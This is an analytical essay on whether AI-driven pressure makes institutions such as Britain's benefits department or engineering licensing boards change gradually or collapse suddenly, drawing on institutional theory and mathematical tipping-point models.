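# Gradual transformation or sudden failure in AI-accelerated institutional change

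## What gradual transformation and sudden failure mean

Institutional change is change in the lasting rules that organise a society and in the bodies that apply them, such as courts, tax authorities, pension schemes and labour markets. Artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up that change. Some institutions may then adapt step by step until they become something else, while others may abruptly stop working with nothing ready to replace them. Researchers disagree about which outcome is more likely and under what conditions, partly because they define "institution", "failure" and "sudden" differently.

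Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, could change gradually or fail suddenly. In 2026 it was testing a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases, to select claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. Staff still decided every case the model selected, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The model could next draft decisions, then caseworkers could approve the drafts in batches, and eventually nobody would read the easy ones. Each step would seem small, but together they would leave software deciding who gets money to live on.

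The department also experienced a sudden failure. In November 2026 its online systems went down after an attack on its networks, and claimants had no access for a fourth consecutive day, according to HotNews.ro's *Atacul cibernetic asupra sistemului de asistență socială din Marea Britanie*, which cited The Guardian. Nobody could file a new claim online or update an existing one. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told parliament that the attack was AI-based, citing the speed and nature of the activity as evidence. Investigators had not said who was behind it.

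### Institution, function, failure

Social scientists disagree about what an institution is and how it differs from an organisation, and Hodgson's *What Are Institutions?* (2006) notes that these endless disputes have led some writers to give up on definitions. A broad definition suits the question about AI, in which an institution is a lasting set of rules, formal or informal, together with the organisations that apply them. Under this definition, a benefits agency includes its offices, the benefit statutes and the working habits of its caseworkers. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen use a tighter definition, in which rule-makers set binding rules for rule-takers and a third party enforces them. Their definition leaves out custom, which matters because a labour market runs partly on unwritten expectations. One is that a junior post trains people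 for a senior one, and AI could undo such an expectation without anyone amending a law.

An institution's function is the work that other people rely on it to do. For example, in its October 2026 statement *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, said the department cannot compromise on paying benefits on time or protecting the personal data it holds. Failure is the loss of function. An agency that pays some people the wrong sum is working badly, and one that cannot pay has failed, though there is a wide grey area between them. If parliament closes an agency and another body makes the same payments the following week, that is not a failure, because the function continues.

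A sudden catastrophic failure requires the rapid loss of a function, severe harm, and no working replacement ready. "Rapid" is best judged against how long repair takes, because a week without rent money does much more harm than a week without a library catalogue. Based on what was public at the end of November, the DWP attack does not meet this standard. Online access was lost, but HotNews.ro described blocked claims and updates, not a halt to payments, and Burnham said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. The attack caused a sudden loss of part of a function. It would have been a catastrophic failure if payments had stopped for a month and people had no other way to get the money.

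Gradual transformation is a series of small steps that turns an institution into a different one while it keeps functioning. It is hard to say when an institution has become different. *Institutional survival and return* (Guardiancich, 2009), a study of pension reform, looks at an institution's "logic of action", roughly the principle behind how it treats the people under its rules. The DWP would keep its old logic if it used a model to sort cases for human review. If a statistical score replaced a caseworker's judgement of someone's circumstances, the logic would have changed, even if the statute and the department's name stayed the same.

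### Four kinds of change

In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen separate the process of institutional change from its result, which gives four combinations. Much of the older scholarship described only two kinds of change, either long periods of small adjustment or short bursts in which everything changed at once.

| Process of change | Result: continuity | Result: discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
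| Incremental | Reproduction by adaptation | Gradual transformation |
| Abrupt | Survival and return | Breakdown and replacement |

In reproduction by adaptation, an institution makes small changes to stay what it is. The DWP has a model that flags child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so caseworkers can step in earlier. According to the National Audit Office, the department estimates that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. The department still uses caseworkers, and the duty to pay has not changed.

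Gradual transformation looks much the same at first, so observers tend to miss it. In *Radical Change as Gradual Transformation*, Dolata (2011) follows genetic engineering through the drug industry from the mid-1970s into the 1990s. Start-ups appeared, large companies learned to do research in partnership with them, and governments wrote a separate body of law. In 2006, drugs with genetically engineered ingredients still made up about 10 percent of the $643 billion global market. The industry still relied on chemistry, but its structure, research and regulation had changed radically. Streeck and Thelen distinguish several modes of such change, including adding new rules to old ones (layering) and letting old rules go out of date (drift).

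Survival and return covers overhauls that fail to bring lasting change. In Guardiancich's examples, the old logic survived in some Czech state enterprises because they never changed owner under certain types of privatisation. It returned in Croatia, which held multi-party elections in 1990 but soon had a de facto single-party system again. Most of those enterprises have since passed into private hands, and Croatia has had a moderately plural party system since 2000. Which cell a case belongs in can therefore depend on the year in which it is assessed.

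Breakdown and replacement is abrupt change that lasts. For example, Kosovo closed its public pension scheme in 2002 and replaced it with private arrangements.

The table has no cell for sudden catastrophic failure. The fourth cell comes closest, but it includes a replacement, and a failure is catastrophic when nothing replaces the institution. The omission is understandable because Streeck and Thelen's introduction describes their subject as institutions in rich, mostly Western democracies, where a working state could usually install a successor. Applying the table to AI requires adding the case of collapse without replacement.

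### Speed is not harm

The table also doesn't show whether a change helps or harms people. Speed isn't a reliable guide to that, since some slow changes are dangerous and some fast ones are safe.

Jacob Hacker's chapter in Streeck and Thelen's book describes slow change for the worse. American social programmes stayed in place while the risks people faced outgrew them, so protection shrank without anyone voting to reduce it. The British tax authority changed quickly and successfully in the spring of 2020. About a month after the government announced a wage subsidy, the authority, which was built to collect money, was paying most of the wages of workers idled by the pandemic.

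The speed of change can also vary over time. The state pension schemes of socialist Europe were sound at first, but decades of amendments made them obscure, financially unsound and illegitimate to the public, while governments drew on them to pay for other things. Guardiancich writes that recession after 1989 then brought them down quickly, because states pushed older unemployed workers into retirement and spending soared just as contributions plummeted. Whether this looks like slow decline or sudden collapse depends on whether a study covers only the 1980s or starts in 1990.

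Gradual transformation and sudden failure are only two of the possible outcomes. An institution may also adapt and stay itself, come through an upheaval with its old logic intact, give way overnight to something better, or decay for decades without ever breaking. Both modes can occur in the same institution, because one can lead to the other and because different parts can be on different paths, as the DWP's claims reviews and its online services were in 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in the debate on AI's existential risks, similarly argues that scenarios should map out the possible branchings, each produced by an identifiable social mechanism, instead of a single trajectory. The useful question about a given institution is then what would move it from one branch to another.

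### Three ways AI speeds change

AI can change an institution's surroundings even if the institution never buys any. The attack on the DWP is one example. A wave of redundancies among office workers would be another, since benefit claims would rise while tax receipts fell. In July 2026 a member of parliament asked how many of the department's staff were considering AI's impact on the welfare system. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that teams in policy, operations and digital were looking at it, but it did not include the number of staff.

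AI can also do the institution's work. The DWP's models are cautious examples, but some American states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan food-stamp applications for likely errors before benefits go out, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). Under stricter federal rules, states face financial penalties if they make too many payment errors, which gives officials a reason to buy the systems before testing them.

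The third channel is the people who reform or dismantle institutions. A government that wants to cut staff or rewrite benefit law can move faster if it expects software to absorb the work. The Public Service Association, a New Zealand trade union, describes something like this in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026). The Ministry of Social Development had lost hundreds of staff when a law passed under urgency swamped it with paperwork, and some beneficiaries had their payments wrongly suspended. The ministry is now expanding automated decision-making. The union has jobs to defend, and its case against automation is a prediction, since by its own account people rather than software processed the change that went wrong. Still, the mechanism it fears is plausible, because the staff who leave are the ones who would have caught the software's mistakes.

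These channels can reinforce one another. An agency may receive more claims because of AI and use AI to process them, while its minister has already budgeted for the expected savings.

### Four scales

How bad a failure is depends on which institutions around it still work. When a single agency breaks down, a working state can lend it staff, reroute payments or pass an emergency law. In a sector, such as education or the drug industry, many organisations have to change before the whole sector does. Dolata finds that technology-driven change at this scale usually takes one to two decades and seldom happens through collapse. For a state, the test is whether the government can still raise revenue, pay what it owes and enforce its laws. If it cannot, the state has to rely on help from other states or rebuild slowly.

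Civilisation, the web of economies, cultures and states on which nearly everyone depends, has no outside source of help. The most alarming claims about AI concern civilisation as a whole. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until a trigger brings collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people lose influence as AI replaces their participation in society.

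Evidence from one of these scales doesn't always apply to another. The recovery of many agencies is weak evidence that a state would recover, because the agencies had the state's help. A sector can also change gradually through many sudden failures inside it, as firms or offices close and others take their customers.

### What would count as evidence

Signs of harm are poor evidence for either gradual transformation or sudden failure. IBTimes UK reports a complaint from the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. If the complaint is correct, the tools harmed people, but that harm is equally consistent with a department that is gradually changing and one that is heading for a breakdown.

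Rising output does not show that an institution is safe from sudden failure either. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people who lean on AI finish tasks faster, but their ability to handle unfamiliar ones grows more slowly and collapses once AI use passes a critical intensity. Although the model does not describe any actual agency, the paper's warning that current performance is a poor proxy for resilience applies to agencies too, since a benefits office can meet every target in the year before it fails.

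Better evidence would come from looking at an institution's fallback capacity and how quickly it fixes problems. Gradual transformation is more plausible if the institution keeps doing its job as AI takes a growing share of the work, if staff could still run the essential parts by hand, and if they find errors faster than errors accumulate. Sudden failure is more likely where staff can no longer do the work by hand, where small outages take longer to fix than they used to, or where many agencies depend on one supplier, so that a single fault affects them all. Published performance figures cover few of these things, and often an agency's only test of them is an unplanned outage.

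*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes tests of whether AI itself is a continuation of earlier general-purpose technologies or a rupture. It counts as a continuation if simple scaling models continue to predict how well AI systems perform, and if computing power, energy and data remain limiting factors. Abrupt failures across domains would point to a rupture. These tests are of limited use for judging institutions, because even a perfectly predictable technology can change faster than a tax office can adapt. The paper predicts that AI will be governable in its median effects but may be singular in its tail risks.

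Observers are also biased. Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars tended to understate change and to classify whatever they saw as minor adjustment. News coverage, by contrast, overemphasizes sudden failure, because reporters are more likely to cover an agency that stops operating than one whose logic slowly changes.

Much also depends on how fast AI is moving. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems. They found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Systems released since then have handled longer tasks. They thought it plausible that progress through 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, which leaves room for dispute over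 how much pressure AI will put on institutions. Education already shows a mismatch between the pace of AI and the pace of reform. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a tool may become obsolete, sometimes within a semester, before a reform built around it has spread.

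## Theories of how institutions and technologies change

Political scientists, economists and archaeologists have each built theories of how institutions change, mostly without AI in mind. Few of these theories include the speed of outside pressure as a variable, so we have to infer the effects of faster pressure from the mechanisms they describe.

### Four modes of gradual change

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) begins with the British House of Lords. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it. Instead, a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative government added life peers in 1958, and a later Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers. The chamber changed from an assembly of aristocrats into a defender of civil liberties without any government replacing it.

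Mahoney and Thelen argue that any set of rules gives more to some people than to others. The winners have to keep defending the rules, and the losers keep looking for ways around them. Rules also never cover every case, so the people who apply them have to interpret them. Mahoney and Thelen expect gradual change to happen in the gap between what a rule says and how officials enforce it.

Four modes of institutional change come from Streeck and Thelen. Layering means adding to the old rules, and drift means leaving them to go out of date. In conversion, people deliberately put existing rules to a new use. Displacement replaces the old rules with new ones, either overnight or slowly as people defect to a rival system.

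Which mode occurs depends on whether defenders of the existing rules have strong or weak veto powers and on how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing the rules. A board that licenses structural engineers can illustrate all four modes. In much of the United States, a licensed engineer must be in "responsible charge" of any design that carries their seal. Suppose AI can produce most of a design, and an engineer who used to seal two a week could now seal forty.

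| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto powers | Layering: the licence stays, and the legislature adds a separate permit for design software | Drift: the wording stays, and engineers seal designs they have barely read |
| Weak veto powers | Displacement: the legislature abolishes the personal licence and certifies software firms instead | Conversion: the board decides that "responsible charge" means auditing the software, not checking the drawings |

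Suppose the engineers' association can block any bill that touches the licence. If the statute lists exactly what an engineer must check, reformers can't reinterpret the rule, so they add to it. The software permit may eventually cover most of the work, leaving the licence as a formality. If the statute says only "responsible charge", practice can change without an amendment. Engineers check less of what they seal, the board ignores it, and the association stops anyone from tightening the definition. If the association is weak, reformers can change the institution directly. A new majority on the board can reinterpret a vague statute, but a precise one has to be replaced.

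The theory may fit a licensing board less well than it fits a parliament. *Gradual institutional change*, a commentary on the book in which the theory appeared, notes that the book's case studies all concern large institutions, such as Suharto's dictatorship in Indonesia and the US Social Security programme, and asks whether smaller ones change in the same way. A board has few members and often one dominant interest group, so a couple of appointments could move it from one cell of the table to another.

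Speed affects the modes differently, though it is not one of the two conditions. Layering, conversion and most displacement require someone to draft a permit, argue for a new reading or pass a law. Drift requires only that the surroundings keep changing while the rules do not. Faster AI should therefore lead to more drift, especially in institutions with strong defenders. Hall gives another reason in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*. People who can't tell how they would fare under new rules may prefer the old ones, and they have more confidence in reforms with a track record. Rules for AI have little track record, and it goes out of date as the technology changes.

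Drift can also end abruptly. Mahoney and Thelen cite Ato Onoma's research on Kenya, where con men sold fake land documents to people who trusted official paper. Politicians neglected the problem, then adopted similar methods themselves. Each fraud depended on public belief in the documents, and together the frauds weakened that belief. An engineer's seal could be abused in the same way, because it is worth money only while builders and insurers believe that someone checked the drawings. Checking could decline for ten years before a bridge collapse destroys that belief within a week.

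### Critical junctures and punctuations

Another tradition describes long periods of stability separated by short periods in which much more is possible. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period must be short relative to what follows, so a decade can count if its effects last a century, but not if the outcome arrives a year later.

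Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate the role of power with the example of which side of the road people drive on. The economist Brian Arthur had used it to show how many small, random choices can add up until everyone follows the majority. They reply that politicians often chose the side. Paris made keeping right official in 1794, after some years of uncertainty, and Napoleon's conquests spread the rule to much of Europe.

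A critical juncture doesn't have to end in change. Leaders may seriously consider an overhaul and then restore the old arrangement. Capoccia and Kelemen want researchers to include these cases, since studying only the overhauls would bias the results. A juncture is also specific to a particular institution. A crisis that opens a country's party system to change may leave its courts as they were, so an AI shock to the labour market would not necessarily be a critical juncture for the tax authority.

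Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish tipping points from critical junctures, which are brief periods when decisions matter far more than before. At a tipping point, a cause that has built up for years finally crosses a threshold. The result may be just as abrupt, but it was becoming steadily more likely all along. For an institution under pressure from AI, the distinction affects when to act. In a critical juncture, it matters a great deal who holds office at the time, whereas with a tipping point, the best time to act may have been years earlier.

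Their theory does not predict how often junctures occur, so it gives no direct reason to expect more of them when pressure speeds up. But their definition requires a juncture's effects to last much longer than the juncture itself. If AI keeps changing what a licensing board has to deal with, the settlement after one crisis may last only until the next. The result would be repeated upheaval, which their theory does not really explain.

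Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attribute abrupt policy change to the limits of attention. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they borrow the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology. Governments can't attend to everything at once, so they leave most subjects to small circles of officials, legislators and interested companies. Such a circle has a policy monopoly as long as outsiders accept its view of the issue. It responds to complaints with small adjustments, which are usually enough.

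The monopoly is in danger when its opponents change that picture or take the dispute to a court, committee or agency that the circle does not control. News coverage then draws in politicians, and their involvement generates more coverage. The result is a punctuation, a large and abrupt policy change after a long period of small ones. American nuclear power is one of their main cases. In the 1950s a small circle promoted it as clean and cheap. Opponents later presented it as dangerous and fought it in licensing hearings, courts and state commissions, and by the 1970s the circle had lost control of the issue.

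In later work, which included tests on budget statistics, Jones and Baumgartner gave more weight to friction, the costs and rules that delay an institution's response until the pressure is strong enough to overcome them. The response is then late and large. If AI creates problems faster while friction stays the same, the backlog grows and the punctuations should become larger. If officials also use AI to read complaints and draft rules, friction may fall and the corrections may become smaller and more frequent. A punctuation is not itself a failure in either case, since a legislature could rewrite the engineers' licensing law in one session without interrupting the licensing of engineers.

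### Institutions that undermine themselves

Institutions can break down without an outside shock. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to study how an institution can bring about its own end. They call an institution self-enforcing if each person's best response to everyone else is to keep behaving as expected. Taken strictly, this definition rules out change from within, because nobody has a reason to deviate until some outside condition changes.

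Their solution is the quasi-parameter, a condition that people can treat as fixed when they decide what to do today, although their behaviour slowly alters it. An institution reinforces itself if the behaviour it produces widens the range of circumstances in which people would go on complying, and undermines itself if that range narrows. Behaviour stays the same through small changes in a quasi-parameter and shifts only when the undermining reaches a critical level, at which the old conduct is no longer anyone's best choice.

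In the licensing example, the number of experienced engineers could be a quasi-parameter. Only experienced people may seal designs, and AI does the work that used to train beginners, so firms hire few beginners and pay senior staff to seal more. Every firm complies with the rules, but each year fewer people gain the experience the rules depend on. Suppose the system needs 400 such engineers to check designs honestly, has 1,000 and loses 30 a year. Every design would still get a proper check for twenty years, or for ten if the system lost 60 a year. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism implies that a faster decline brings failure sooner without making it any more visible beforehand.

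Greif and Laitin describe a French case in which fallback capacity disappeared in a similar way. As the state took more control of the national economy, it bypassed local business associations and eventually undermined them. In the 1980s the left tried to revive the economy from the bottom up and failed, because the state could find no organised local business partner.

They also recount Thelen's comparison of the parties that dominated Sweden and Italy after the Second World War. The Swedish party owed its position to successful policies, and it could still recruit and compete after losing an election. The Italian party relied on patronage and virtually collapsed after defeat and scandal. By this logic, a licensing board that people value for its inspections is more likely to survive a bad year than one they tolerate only because the law requires them to.

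Mahoney and Thelen object that Greif and Laitin don't show how to identify quasi-parameters in advance, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants warning signs. The supply of experienced engineers is an obvious candidate, but insurers' trust in the seal might collapse first, and a board that monitored only the number of engineers would miss it. Mahoney and Thelen do, however, discuss a similar case. In Dan Slater's account of Indonesia, Suharto balanced military and civilian organisations against one another to concentrate power in his own hands. This gradually changed the regime while it looked stable, weakening those organisations' independent capacity for coercion and paving the way for the regime's collapse.

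### The objection that institutions block change

Capoccia argues in *When do institutions "bite"?* that gradualist theory portrays institutions as too easy to change. If people are always reinterpreting the rules and forming new coalitions against them, it is hard to see how rules constrain anyone, or why so many survive. He identifies two ways existing institutions help their defenders.

Categories can become entrenched when many connected laws use them. The public comes to think in those terms, and judges and officials risk their reputations by departing from them. After 1945, West Germany wrote a distinction between legitimate and illegitimate political activity into its constitution, its party law and its rules on public employment. Germans have often fought over how to apply the distinction, and enforcement has been uneven, but it remained relatively stable for about 65 years. "Licensed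 engineer" may be another such category where building codes, insurance policies and courts all rely on it.

Incumbents who control the timing of a reform can also wait for public interest to fade, as it usually does. In the mid-1990s the Dutch government responded to unusual press interest in shareholder rights by proposing to reduce the protection of large shareholders. It negotiated with managers' associations for two years and accepted a compromise close to the managers' position. By then the press and the public had lost interest, and business lobbying kept even the compromise from becoming law.

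Gradualists can answer this objection with Mahoney and Thelen's earlier framework, which already accounts for blocked reform by treating strong veto powers as one of the conditions for drift. A veto preserves a rule's wording, but the rule's effects can still change. Capoccia accepts that controlling the timing of reform resembles drift in some ways, and he presents his argument as an addition to gradualist theory. His objection is strong for formal rules but weaker for what those rules accomplish, which is what the people who depend on an institution care about.

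Stalling may also work less well against AI than it did against Dutch shareholders. The managers could wait because the pressure on them came from a temporary burst of publicity, but a licensing board that waits two years will probably face more capable software. The board may keep its statute intact while unchecked designs accumulate, adding to the kind of backlog that Baumgartner and Jones expect to end in a punctuation.

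### Technology and the readiness of a replacement

Theories of technological change focus more on whether something new is ready when the old arrangement gives way. Frank Geels, a Dutch innovation scholar, set out one such theory in *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (2002), using the move from sail to steam as his case. In his theory, a niche is a protected space, such as a subsidised trial or a military contract, where a new technology can improve before it has to compete. The regime is the established way of doing something, including the skills, regulations, suppliers and habits that fit the existing technology. The landscape is the wider setting, including wars and demographic change, that nobody in the regime controls.

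Regimes mostly change through small improvements. In Geels's theory, a larger transition happens when changes in the landscape destabilise the regime while a niche technology is good enough to take over. In *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (2007), Geels and Johan Schot added that the kind of transition depends on how large the pressure is and whether a mature alternative exists when it comes. Under moderate pressure, with no mature alternative, incumbents adjust the regime themselves. They may also adopt useful parts from niches and change the regime's structure piece by piece. If the pressure is large and sudden and a mature alternative exists, the alternative takes over. If none exists, the regime breaks down and several candidates compete, possibly for a long time, before one prevails.

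This theory comes closest to specifying when a failure leaves no working replacement. Suppose one state has spent five years testing a way to certify design software. If builders in other states lose faith in engineers' seals, those states can copy its method. Without such a trial, they would have several unproven schemes and no accepted way to show that a bridge is safe. In this theory, faster pressure is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time for alternatives to mature. But the theory is awkward to apply to AI, which can be a niche technology in one office, part of the regime in another and a landscape pressure on both. Critics have long complained that "landscape" is a catch-all for whatever the other two levels leave out.

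In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez, an economist of technology, identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, each taking roughly half a century to spread. Each begins with an installation phase, when investors pour money into the new industries, which builds infrastructure but also inflates a bubble. Institutions designed for the previous technology fit the new one badly. A crash follows, then a turning point in which governments rewrite the rules. In the deployment phase, the technology spreads through the whole economy and more people share the gains.

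Faster installation would presumably widen the mismatch between technology and institutions by the time the crash comes. It would not necessarily speed up the institutional repair afterward, which depends on politics. By Perez's dates, the turning point lasted about two years around 1848 and more than a decade in the United States after 1929. An economy could therefore install AI in ten years and spend another ten debating pensions, taxes and bank regulation.

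The main criticism of such phases is that historians fit them to events afterwards. Five revolutions make a small sample, and the fifth was incomplete when Perez wrote. Her book treated the collapse of internet shares in 2000 as the crash of the computing age. After the financial crisis of 2008, she described the two events as a double bubble within the same turning point. This may be correct, but a scheme that can accommodate a second crash afterwards is of limited use for predicting one. Its predictions for AI also depend on how AI is classified. Perez has placed AI within the computing revolution, which would make it part of deployment, whereas someone who considers it a sixth revolution would expect a crash still to come. Her scheme is more useful as a reminder that institutions lag behind technology than for predicting when each phase will occur.

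### Complexity and collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding offices, specialists and rules that all take resources to maintain. Early additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less for the same resources, until the society uses much of what it has just to maintain its position. With few reserves left, it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Tainter's best-known case is the western Roman Empire, whose emperors debased the coinage and raised taxes to pay for the army and administration while peasants abandoned land they could no longer afford to farm.

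He defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of complexity, where "rapid" can mean up to a few decades. He allows that some people may be better off without an empire that takes more from them than it gives. He also thinks that a state surrounded by equally complex rivals is unlikely to collapse, because a neighbour would absorb it first.

If problems arrive faster, a society that responds to each one with a new office or rule reaches diminishing returns sooner. AI could delay this by making administration cheaper, as a new source of energy could in Tainter's account. It could also add to the administrative burden. For example, the licensing board might issue permits for design software, then set up an office to audit the permits and a panel to hear appeals against the audits. The theory does not predict which effect would be larger. Nobody has a good measure of the return on complexity,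 so the point where it starts to fall is easiest to identify after a society has collapsed.

### Real conflicts and differences of time span

Some of these theories disagree less than they appear to, because whether a change looks sudden depends partly on the period studied, as with the pension schemes of socialist Europe. Parliament's curbing of the Lords in 1911 was abrupt for the peers who lost their veto, but it was one step in a reform that took most of a century. One of Perez's half-century surges can contain a crash that is a critical juncture for banking law. Capoccia calls the debate over whether significant change is usually abrupt or gradual "somewhat beside the point", since researchers have documented many cases of both.

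Even if everyone studied the same decade, they would also differ over what a long period without rule changes means. Capoccia argues that unchanged rules may show that incumbents are strong, while on Greif and Laitin's account the institution could also be close to losing its support. Someone deciding whether to intervene in the licensing board would need to know which applies, and couldn't tell from the board's formal rules. They would have to find out how many engineers can still check a design unaided and whether insurers would accept the seal if the law did not require it.

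The theories also conflict over layering. Mahoney and Thelen treat it as a way for an institution to change while it keeps operating, although they note that additions can compromise its original core. In Tainter's theory, each addition must also bring enough benefit to justify the resources needed to maintain it, so an institution can adapt successfully many times and still end up weaker.

The theories also differ over what follows a break. In Perez's sequence, crisis leads to deployment. A critical juncture ends in a new settlement or the restoration of the old one, and a punctuation produces a new policy. Geels and Schot allow for a long interval without an accepted successor, and Tainter allows for the loss of a whole level of organisation. A finding that AI makes abrupt change more common would therefore fit nearly all the theories that expect breaks, and most of those breaks would leave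 a working institution behind. Of these theories, only Geels and Schot's includes the readiness of a successor as a variable that someone could check before a break.

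## Models in which steady pressure ends in sudden failure

Greif and Laitin describe institutions that break at a critical level, and Jones and Baumgartner describe pressure that builds until it overcomes friction. Neither account shows how to calculate when a particular institution will break. Mathematical models allow that calculation, but only by reducing an institution to a few quantities. They are useful mainly because they make explicit the assumption that leads from steady pressure to a sudden break.

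### Thresholds and hidden discontent

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

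If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, someone would still break the window, but nobody would be willing to go second, so the riot would end with one rioter. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

At each step, the share of people rioting equals the share whose thresholds were at or below the previous step's level, and the process stops when the share no longer changes. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2.

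The same arithmetic could apply to the insurers who accept a structural engineer's seal. Suppose each insurer would stop accepting the seal once a certain number of others had, and that this number falls slightly with every year that engineers seal AI-produced designs without reading them. Almost all the insurers would keep accepting the seal for years, until nearly all of them stopped at about the same time. A survey of their average confidence in the seal would not show how close that point was.

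The riot example is extremely sensitive partly because it assumes that people never act on impulse. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), Macy and Evtushenko let each person occasionally join too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of about 3 percent in one version. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because a chance action could carry a cascade past a gap in the thresholds. But chance actions could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first. One stubborn insurer is therefore weak protection for the engineers' seal.

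Thresholds explain how a break can be abrupt, but not why it surprises the people involved. The economist Timur Kuran attributes the surprise to preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political preference that differs from one's private one. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models people as weighing the rewards of backing the stronger side against the discomfort of hiding what they think. In one of his examples, a government is secure if people expect less than 20 percent of the public to side openly with the opposition. If they expect more, support for the opposition climbs to 100 percent. Private discontent can grow for years without changing what anyone says in public.

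Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy ended, a CIA study called the country an island of stability. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991) and suggested that Soviet conservatives might have blocked the revolutions of 1989 if events had moved more slowly.

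Something milder could happen in a benefits office where caseworkers privately distrust the software but approve its decisions because their colleagues do. Public calm is consistent with both real support and hidden discontent, so the theory explains why people miss the signs of a break but doesn't show which calm institutions are in danger.

### Two stable states

Another group of models describes systems that can settle into either of two states under the same conditions. A simple example is

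dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x could measure how well a benefits office works, with positive values for a working office and negative values for a failed one. The left side is the rate at which x changes, and a is the office's outside support, which turns negative when demands exceed resources. The other terms make each state reinforce itself. A working office keeps experienced staff, who help it keep working, while a failing office loses them. When a is 0, x settles at either 1 or −1.

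Suppose the office starts at x = 1 and support, a, falls slowly from 0. When a reaches −0.38, x has fallen by 0.37 to 0.63, so the office works less well but still works. The working state disappears at about a = −0.385. When a reaches −0.39, x slides to about −1.16, a further drop of 1.79 after only 0.01 more lost support.

Reversing the last cut doesn't restore the office. If a rises back to −0.3, x stays near −1.13, because the failed state is also stable at that level of support. Even at a = 0, where the office once worked well, x remains at −1. Support has to rise above +0.385 before the failed state disappears and the office recovers. Engineers and ecologists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. An agency that has lost its trained staff may likewise need far more money to recover than it would have taken to keep them.

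This equation gives a simple mathematical form to Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk. But the two stable states come from the x³ term, which a modeller chooses. A real office might get worse in proportion to its cuts and improve when the money returns. Its managers would need evidence of a second stable state before they treated a small cut as potentially irreversible.

### When speed causes the failure

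In the equation above, a slow enough decline in support leads to failure at the same point however long it takes. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, studied a different mechanism, rate-induced tipping, in which a system fails because conditions change faster than it can follow. They were writing about the climate, but their simplest example is general:

dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

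L stands for outside conditions and rises at a steady rate r, and m is a fixed positive number. For every fixed value of L, x has a stable state, so no level of L is dangerous in itself. But the stable state moves as L rises, and x has to keep up with it.

The gap, x + L, changes at the rate (x + L)² − m + r, so it can hold steady only if its square equals m − r. Since a square can't be negative, a stable response exists only while r is below m. At r = m, the stable response merges with an unstable one, and when r exceeds m, neither exists.

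In an example with m = 1, the gap starts at its resting value of −1. If r = 0.5, the gap settles at about −0.71. The system lags behind its ideal state but follows it indefinitely. If r = 1.5, the gap changes at a rate of (x + L)² + 0.5, which is always positive, so it grows without limit.

Now let L rise by 5 in total in both cases. At the slower rate this takes 10 units of time and the system survives. At the faster rate it takes 3.3 units and the system fails. Stopping the rise within about the first 2.7 units would have saved it, but after that x is too far behind to return even if L stays still. This is the clearest formal sense in which acceleration itself causes failure, because the total change is the same and only the speed differs.

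A system that is already struggling can only tolerate slower change. In this example, if a disturbance has pushed the gap to 0.5 before L begins to rise, the critical rate falls from 1 to 0.75. Similarly, an agency recovering from a cyberattack might fail to absorb a change in its work that it could have handled a year earlier.

Ashwin and colleagues also analyse a simpler case in which the lag equals the speed of change divided by the speed of adjustment. Suppose AI creates 30 new kinds of problem a year for an engineers' licensing board, and the board resolves its backlog at a continuous rate of half per year. The backlog would level off at 60. If AI doubled both the arrival of problems and the board's speed, the backlog would still be 60. Under this mechanism, AI is dangerous when it speeds up the surroundings more than it speeds up the institution and the resulting lag is more than the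 institution can survive.

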